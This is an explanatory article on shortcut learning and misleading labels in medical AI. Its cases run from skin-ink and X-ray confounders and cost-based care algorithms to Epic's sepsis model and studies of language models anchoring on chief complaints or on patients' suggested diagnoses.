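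For skin cancer, researchers could test a suspected cue, surgical ink, directly by adding it. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a network trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin lesions, which European regulators had already approved as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, so the two images of each lesion formed a counterfactual pair.

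The network misclassified 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma when the images had no ink and 58 when they did, so its specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly cleared) fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the marked images to leave only the lesion, false alarms dropped to three. The network found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. It probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the training images of melanomas, although the study did not confirm this. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so something else around the lesions may have influenced the network too.

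### COVID-19 and the worst case

When COVID-19 appeared, researchers trying to detect it on chest X-rays had very few images of infected patients. Several groups took these images from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the disease perfectly. University of Washington researcher Joseph Janizek told the university's Allen School that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

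DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach with 408 positive X-rays, many from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection showed a similar drop, even though the infected and uninfected patients in Spain came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 on them.

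The team then altered individual images. In one test, they swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Both changes were much larger than almost all of those from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The position of the shoulders also affected the network's predictions.

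A test at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in both collections. If either was related to COVID-19 in both places, a model could use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not think such systems had seen much, if any, clinical use. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear from the Allen School's account whether doctors had used it for patients or only for research.

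Later work suggests that collecting images carefully can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for two cues, sharpness and contrast, in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled from public sources. It found neither in the three collections that medical professionals had curated, though these could still contain other cues.

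### What knee X-rays "revealed" about beer

In 2024, researchers in New Hampshire and Vermont trained networks on a deliberately silly task. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how the networks learned to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The researchers used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ZME Science reports scores of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, which are far from perfect but too high to attribute to luck.

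The networks more likely picked up differences in equipment or clinical site that varied with patients' eating and drinking habits than any effect of beans on the knee. The same group, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), had shown that this was possible in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. They trained a model that identified, with over 95% accuracy, the clinic where an X-ray had been taken. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks learned others that they had not used before.

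A doctor who read that a network could predict beer drinking from an image of a knee would suspect a mistake, but might take an equally accurate prediction of future knee pain for a discovery.

### Gene mutations on pathology slides

Misleading correlations can come from biology as well as from scanners. Doctors choose some cancer drugs based on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, and usually need a laboratory test to detect these biomarkers. Many research groups have tried to predict them from the stained tissue slides that pathologists already examine, which would be faster and cheaper than laboratory testing.

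In March 2026, the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* announced Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas's large study of such systems. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026). The researchers asked whether models detected each biomarker through its own effects on the tissue or through other features that tend to occur with it.

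In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that a tumour's DNA repair is faulty. A model trained to detect BRAF mutations can therefore score well by detecting MSI, but it will tend to be wrong when a tumour has one without the other. Such an error could affect treatment because the two biomarkers point towards different drugs, according to researchers quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*.

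To separate the two, the researchers tested models within groups of patients who were alike in the accompanying feature, for instance only those with MSI. Within such a group, a model could not use MSI to predict BRAF mutations, and accuracy often fell substantially. It also fell when patients were grouped by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, or by total number of mutations.

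The comparison with grade may matter more to a hospital. In some tasks the AI systems scored just over 80%, while predictions from grade alone scored around 75%. A pathologist has already assessed the grade, so the systems added about five percentage points to what the hospital could predict without them.

A 2026 review of 110 studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, concludes that slides contain information about biomarkers and that AI can extract it. This is consistent with the drop within groups, because a slide may show that a tumour has MSI without showing much about BRAF. A single overall score for "BRAF prediction" does not distinguish detecting one from detecting the other. The Warwick team wants developers to report results within groups and still sees a place for these models in research, screening and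 triage.

### Do large pretrained models still do this?

Many developers now start from a large model that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, rather than training a network from scratch for each disease. The large model converts each new image into a list of numbers, and a much smaller model learns to make the diagnosis from that list. If the numbers contain information about the scanner or the patient's sex, the smaller model can use that information whenever it correlates with the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for finding such information, warns that one pretrained model could pass the same shortcut on to many diagnostic tools.

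DeGrave and colleagues had already tried a small version of this arrangement. They took a network trained only on ordinary photographs, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a simple statistical model to the features it produced from chest X-rays. Performance fell at the new hospitals, as it had before. The general-purpose features evidently carried enough information about an image's source for the simple model to exploit.

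The evidence that the newest systems rely on shortcuts is only suggestive. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both general-purpose and medically adapted models that take in images and text. The models had good average accuracy but failed severely on particular findings. These failures do not show that a shortcut was responsible, because a model may also fail on a finding it never learned to recognise.

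More data may not solve the problem either. Another 10,000 images from the same two hospitals would repeat the same correlation, giving a network even more examples of it to learn from. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the general point that adding data does not necessarily help, and recommends checking images for such problems before training. Larger collections help if they include patients in whom the cue and the disease do not occur together, such as people with an untreated pneumothorax.

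### When is a correlated feature useful?

Doctors routinely use correlated features. They should consider a patient's age when diagnosing pneumonia, for example, even though age does not cause the disease in the way that bacteria do. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that a system which judged a patient to be elderly, and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, would be using a shortcut that was "not wrong per se". He objected that a doctor would expect the result to reflect patterns of disease in the image and would not know that it partly reflected age.

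A correlated feature can improve a diagnosis if the correlation also holds among the patients for whom doctors will use the system, as it often does for age. Chest drains are correlated with pneumothorax in hospitals everywhere, but they fail this condition because the patients who most need a diagnosis have not had a drain yet. Whoever inserted a drain presumably knew about the pneumothorax already.

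The feature should also add information the doctor doesn't already have, or the doctor may count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's lungs alone suggest a 20% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The X-ray came from a portable machine, which doubles the odds because patients X-rayed this way tend to be sicker, so the network's estimate is 33%. A doctor who knows that the patient is too ill to leave the bed, but not that the estimate already reflects this, might double the odds again and arrive at 50%. The network's estimate was reasonable, but the doctor's adjustment would have been correct only if that estimate had been based on the lungs alone.

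Whether a correlation is good enough also depends on what doctors do with the prediction. A slide model that detects BRAF mutations mainly through MSI might still help a laboratory decide which tumours to test first, as long as the laboratory tests the others too. If the model replaced the laboratory test, a patient whose tumour has MSI but no BRAF mutation could receive a drug that targets BRAF mutations.

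## What happens when the data record care instead of illness?

Very little enters a health record unless somebody sought care or gave it. A diagnosis is recorded after a visit, a laboratory result after a clinician orders the test, and a bill after the patient manages to get treatment. A model trained on such records can go wrong in two ways. Its label may be a proxy, such as cost, that measures care rather than illness. Or the label may be sound, but the inputs reflect what clinicians already suspected or did.

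### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

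The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were accurate for both groups in the study, 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 in costs the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores their blood pressure and diabetes were less well controlled.

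The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, such as transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the difference in spending was in the label.

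The researchers then trained three models on the same inputs with different labels, and compared the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
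| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters only if the programme is meant to find the patients who cost the most.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimate that, without the bias, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They reached this larger, often quoted figure by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. This used illness recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict. No model has that information in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

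The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the disparity, as Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. That difference could easily be due to chance.

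The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is still partly a record of care, because it misses a patient's diabetes if nobody has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may also understate how ill Black patients are, though by less than cost does. Cost was still a defensible choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The original score would also suit a finance department forecasting next year's spending.

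### Learning urgency from triage nurses

A developer who wants a model to judge urgency faces a similar choice of label. Large collections of emergency visits contain the level that a nurse assigned on arrival, but few contain a later expert judgement of the correct level. Lee, Shang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 visits from one such collection, MIMIC-IV-ED, and warn in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025) that its nurse-assigned levels are "quite prone to mistakes". They give no error rate, but the Californian figures from Sax and colleagues add up to a wrong level at about 32% of visits. In Korea, Moon and colleagues asked three experts to reassess 1,267 patients in 2019, and the experts disagreed with the nurse in about 15% of cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Californian team worked back from the care that patients received, while the Korean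 experts read the notes.

Label errors make it hard to tell whether a model is improving. When Lee and colleagues had an LLM reason step by step before choosing a level, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.9% on teaching cases from the ESI handbook and barely changed on the Korean patients. On MIMIC it fell from 56.8% to 51.0%. The researchers suggest that faulty labels may partly explain the fall, since a model that reasons its way to the right level is marked wrong whenever the nurse chose a different one. The MIMIC records also contain less clinical information, so the reasoning may have been worse.

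The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If nurses put one in five high-risk patients at level 3 instead of level 2, for no consistent reason, level 2 is still the most common label for these patients, and a model trained on enough of them will usually predict it. But if the errors follow a cue, and nurses assign level 3 to 60% of high-risk patients who have panic disorder in their records, level 3 becomes the most common label for that group. A model that always chooses the most likely label will then assign level 3 to all of them. It will agree with the nurses 60% of the time but miss every urgent case in the group, including the 40% that the nurses recognised.

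### Why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia

A model can mislead even when its labels are beyond dispute. In 2015, Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues described a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated at home. A neural network predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another method, which produced readable rules from the same data, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

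Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because doctors knew the disease was dangerous for them and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. The network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could inspect, so the team decided not to use it on patients.

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die after intensive care, that 20% would die if sent home, and that 10% of other patients die under their usual treatment. A model trained on these outcomes will correctly predict a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. If a hospital uses those predictions to decide whom to send home, it will send patients with asthma home first, raising their risk to 20%. The ranking is unsuitable for this decision because it reflects the risk of death under current care, and the hospital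 needs to know the risk without that care. Checking the model's inputs for treatments would not reveal the problem, because asthma is a characteristic of the patient.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate as the network but displayed the effect of each input as a graph. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see the pattern and remove it.

### What the timing of a blood test reveals

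Sometimes the input is something a clinician did. In a 2018 study in the *BMJ*, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber looked at 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, knowing whether a doctor had ordered the test helped predict whether the patient would be alive three years later. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare timing with results, the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test predicted survival better than the result did.

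A likely reason is that a doctor who orders blood tests at three in the morning is usually worried. The doctor may have noticed grey skin or laboured breathing that were never recorded as data, and those signs still matter when the test result is normal. The time of the order therefore carries information about the patient that the doctor already had.

### Does the Epic sepsis model follow the doctors?

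In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, so a warning before doctors notice anything would be valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score throughout the hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

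The first version of Epic's sepsis model had problems with both its label and its inputs. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Its AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team attributed the difference from Epic's results to the company's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. A billing code records that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, and is a poor guide to when the illness began.

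The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection. In the timeline below, the patient and his scores are invented, but the intervals between the orders and the formal diagnosis are medians from Michigan patients. The Michigan hospital set the alert at a score of 6.

| Time | What happens | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The hospital admits a man with a fever and a cough | 2 |
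| 13:00 | A doctor finds him confused and suspects sepsis | 4 |
| 13:05 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 13:14 to 13:17 | The doctor orders blood cultures and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen | 4 |
| 13:20 | The software recalculates the score with the new orders in the record and raises an alert | 7 |
| 14:00 | The man meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 9 |
| Next day | He is in intensive care | 25 |

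A researcher who counts every score before sepsis began at 14:00 will credit the model with a warning 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert. If the researcher counts only scores before the first order, at 13:05, the model missed this patient.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made this comparison for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

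| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the formal criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, only 5% of the model's alerts were correct, about the same as if it had flagged patients at random. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

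Reliance on orders doesn't explain the whole drop, because the record also contains less data early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the formal criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same interval, compared with 0.09 for the basic model, which roughly suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from having less data. The basic model's AUC of 0.51 also shows that removing orders from the inputs is not enough to produce an early warning.

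The formal criteria make the problem worse because patients meet them late. Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis, requires organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection, which researchers usually identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met this definition. A model trained to predict when patients meet the definition could therefore warn clinicians hours before that point and still be too late to help.

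### Has the second version fixed this?

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that replaced the original regression with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. They say it addresses earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as an input. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

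The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is the best evidence that the new model does more than reflect doctors' earlier decisions. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

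These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.47 for the old version. Wong and colleagues included emergency patients, many of whom went home within hours and were easy to classify as free of sepsis. The old model also did better in this population, with an AUC of up to 0.84. Because the sepsis label required cultures and antibiotics, the study counted no sepsis cases that doctors failed to treat, and a warning would help most in those cases. Clinicians could also see the alerts, so an alert that led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics could have helped create the sepsis label that made the alert count as correct. However, recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived.

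Epic's model also still depends somewhat on clinicians. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available, and a clinician has to order that test. Because of this advice, the study excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each health system.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of visible alerts by studying 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area while the new model ran with its scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUC was still 0.86 by the usual method, which takes one peak score per patient. But a nurse has to decide whether each alert means sepsis when it arrives. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true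 one.

Wong and colleagues found better results for individual predictions, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.86 over four hours. Their hospitals, unlike the Boston hospitals, had adjusted the model to local patients. Tuttle and colleagues also made their first assessment two hours after admission, so their figure does not cover sepsis that began earlier. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

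Better prediction would matter little if it didn't improve patients' outcomes. After the 2024 Michigan findings, an Epic spokesperson responded in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had published evidence of better outcomes with the same model. A small randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. But Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

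A recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a much larger benefit. It compares 14,254 encounters after one health system made Epic's scores visible with 86,884 from before. Inpatient mortality from all causes was 1.21%, about a third below the expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower. If sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, the alerts alone would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to produce this result. Other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, probably account for much of the difference.

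### When is a clinician's suspicion worth using?

Defenders of these models can fairly reply that a doctor's suspicion is evidence. Doctors notice things that no database contains, and a model built without their orders would lose some of that information. This defence holds for forecasting. A hospital forecasting how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow should use every order in the record, because it doesn't matter whether the doctors already know which patients are deteriorating. Similarly, the asthma pattern improves predictions of deaths from pneumonia under current treatment.

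It also works for passing one person's suspicion on to somebody else. In the timeline, the alert at 13:20 gave the doctor no new information, but it might have prompted a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics or a nurse to give them sooner. This may be how an alert can speed up treatment even if it flags few cases before doctors recognise them. A hospital with this aim should measure the time from order to first dose, which the AUC doesn't measure.

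The defence fails when the model is meant to detect an illness before anyone else does, or when its score will be used to decide who goes without care. It also fails when no clinician is involved yet, as when a patient describes symptoms at home, because there are no orders to learn from. Relying on the score could also make it less accurate. If the doctor at 13:00 had waited for an alert before ordering anything, the new orders that raised the score from 4 to 7 would not have been in the record.

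## Do language models anchor on the first complaint or on a suggested explanation?

Language models can work from a patient's own words before any clinician has ordered a test, so they don't have to depend on doctors' suspicions as Epic's first sepsis model did. An emergency department conversation usually starts with the *chief complaint*, the main reason for the visit, and the patient may also suggest a cause ("it's probably just a panic attack"). But a model could give either of these too much weight and neglect what comes up later.

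### Assigning an ESI level as a conversation unfolds

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on triage conversations that broke off at different points. Most tests of LLMs in triage use complete records that a nurse has already written up. The team used LLM-based software to turn 425 MIMIC-IV-ED records, split roughly equally among the five ESI levels, into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations.

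Each model received the ESI rules and assigned a level at five checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint came after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and the others came after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns. The models also assigned a level from each complete record.

The study measured agreement with the reference level by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Errors count by the square of their size, so assigning level 5 to a patient at level 1 counts 16 times as much as assigning level 2. Small errors therefore lower the score only a little, but avoiding the extreme levels lowers it a lot. With equal numbers of patients at each level, a nurse who was one level out for 23 patients in 100 and right about the rest would score about 0.94. A system that assigned level 2 to everyone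 at levels 1 and 2, and level 3 to everyone else, would score only 0.5, even though it never ranked a less urgent patient above a more urgent one.

| Model | Complete record | Simulated: complaint only | Simulated: whole conversation | Clinician-written: complaint only | Clinician-written: whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
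| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |

Every model did much worse on the simulated conversations than on the records. Seeing the rest of the conversation did not help. Between the first and last checkpoints, agreement clearly fell for the two Qwen models and did not clearly change for the other four. The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3, and they under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint.

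Results on the clinician-written conversations look less bad. Gemma 4 31B scored as well on them as on the records, and Qwen 3.5 9B scored slightly better, although the conversations and records involved different patients. This sample is too small to show whether the later turns helped. For five of the six models, the confidence interval for the change between the first and last checkpoints runs from a loss of at least 0.14 to a gain of at least 0.18.

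Srirag and colleagues also switched on the models' built-in reasoning modes, told them to plan before answering, and tried taking the majority of five answers. None of these methods helped consistently. On whole simulated conversations, Claude's agreement fell from 0.346 to between 0.263 and 0.289. A vote among the six models would not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes (their average agreement with one another was above 0.7).

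### Does it matter that the complaint comes first?

To see whether the models were anchoring on the opening turns, the researchers altered the simulated conversations and measured how much agreement changed.

| Change to the conversation | Change in kappa at the first checkpoint | Change in kappa at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Opening turns removed | −0.026 to −0.206 | −0.010 to −0.089, clear in three of six models |
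| Opening turns moved to the end | same as removal | −0.034 to +0.013, clear in none |
| Pairs of turns shuffled | −0.092 to −0.253 | −0.025 to +0.018, clear in none |
| Some or all of the first half of the later turns removed | about 0 | about 0 |

The opening complaint matters a great deal at the first checkpoint, when a model has little other information. By the end, removing it made a clear difference to only three models, and moving it or shuffling the turns made no clear difference to any. If the complaint were influential because it came first, putting it last should have changed the results. The models may still give the complaint too much weight, but this looks more like overweighting a prominent cue than anchoring in the strict sense. However, the test could miss some effects of order, because a shuffle that corrected ten patients' levels and made ten others wrong could leave the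 overall agreement unchanged.

The last row of the table is better evidence for the researchers' main claim, that the models make little use of later turns. Removing up to half of those turns did not affect agreement. But no test removed the second half, so a vital sign recorded there could still have influenced the level.

### Finding a red flag without acting on it

Srirag and colleagues argue against the idea that models ignore later evidence because they fail to notice it. When they asked Claude and GPT to list the red flags after the opening turns, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated patient at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5. All six models could also reconstruct something close to the chief complaint from the later turns alone.

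These results show that the models can find the information when prompted to, but not that they did so while assigning a level. The second result also shows that the later turns repeat much of the complaint, which may be why removing the opening had so little effect by the end.

The researchers then measured the probability that each of the four open models gave to the reference level. They report it as surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, so higher surprisal means lower probability. On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose at every checkpoint for all four models. For Qwen 3.5 27B, it rose from 2.51 to 3.71, which means the typical probability of the reference level fell from about 8% to 2.4%. A model that gave every level an equal probability would have given it 20%.

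Srirag and colleagues conclude that more evidence moves the models away from the right answer, but growing overconfidence could produce the same numbers. If a model already assigns the wrong level, and its probability for the right one drops from 1% to 0.01%, surprisal for that patient rises by 4.6 although the assigned level stays the same. This would be consistent with the results, in which surprisal rose while agreement mostly stayed flat. On the clinician-written conversations the pattern was weaker, and surprisal for the smaller Gemma model fell overall, from 4.64 to 4.04.

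### How three clinicians compared

Three clinicians then read 50 of the simulated conversations. At each checkpoint, the clinicians and the models could either assign a level or wait for more. The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, and their kappas ranged from 0.887 to 0.943. The models usually decided after a quarter or half of the later turns. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295, and the two smallest scored close to 0.

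The clinicians found the right level from the simulated conversations, so the conversations contained the information needed. The size of the gap is less certain. Gemma 4 31B had scored at least 0.457 at every checkpoint on the full set of 425, when it had to answer, so the smaller sample or the option to stop early may have lowered its score in this comparison. The clinicians were co-authors of the study and had three months to two years of emergency experience, though they did not see the reference levels. They did not have to assign a level after four turns, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from the later evidence.

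The balanced sample also makes the models look worse than they might in practice. A fifth of the patients were at level 1, but patients that ill are rare in real departments. A tendency to choose levels 2 and 3 causes far more errors in such a sample than it would in an ordinary department, although the few level 1 patients there would still wait too long.

The way patients talk could explain part of the drop from records to conversations. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when cases are told in the patient's own voice, even though the retellings are meant to preserve the facts. In that case, some of the apparent failure to weigh evidence would be difficulty with conversational language. That difficulty cannot explain why the later turns added so little, because the opening turns were conversational too.

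Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes similar trouble outside triage. In the study it covers, 21 general-purpose models received 29 standard cases in stages and often did poorly at listing the possible illnesses. This could happen because a model settles on one diagnosis too soon or because it doesn't know the alternatives.

### When the patient already has a theory

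BiasMedQA, an earlier experiment with suggested diagnoses (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2024), inserted sentences into medical exam questions to imitate common clinical biases. Srirag and colleagues cite it among studies in which models shifted towards such cues and the usual remedies did not eliminate the effect.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, put the suggestion into a conversation, using 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the neutral version, it described the case fully. In the biased version, it adopted the most misleading wrong answer as its own theory, emphasised the details that supported it and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test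 chose one of the four answers.

The study tested six models, all now old, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. Their accuracy in neutral conversations was within six percentage points of their accuracy on the written questions, so the conversation alone had little effect on accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' simulated patients used textbook phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the results on patients' own voices.

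The patient's theory lowered accuracy far more, by 7.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, but its errors were not random, since 81% of them matched the patient's theory. It therefore gave the patient's incorrect theory as its answer in about 61% of all its consultations.

For the other models, between about 47% and 81% of errors matched the patient's theory. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the patient's influence, because the researchers chose the most tempting wrong answer as the theory, and models would probably have picked it in more than a third of their errors anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence, since the facts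 of each case stayed the same.

Instructions to the models helped only a little. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, and GPT-4o recovered more than half of the accuracy it had lost. Warning them about bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered it for four of the six models. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, did not help.

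### Did splitting the work solve the problem?

Zuo and colleagues got better results with a two-part system. One model talked to the patient, then passed the transcript to o1-mini, an OpenAI model designed for step-by-step reasoning, which chose the answer.

| Model talking to the patient | Same model decides: neutral patient | Same model decides: patient with a theory | o1-mini decides: neutral patient | o1-mini decides: patient with a theory |
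|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
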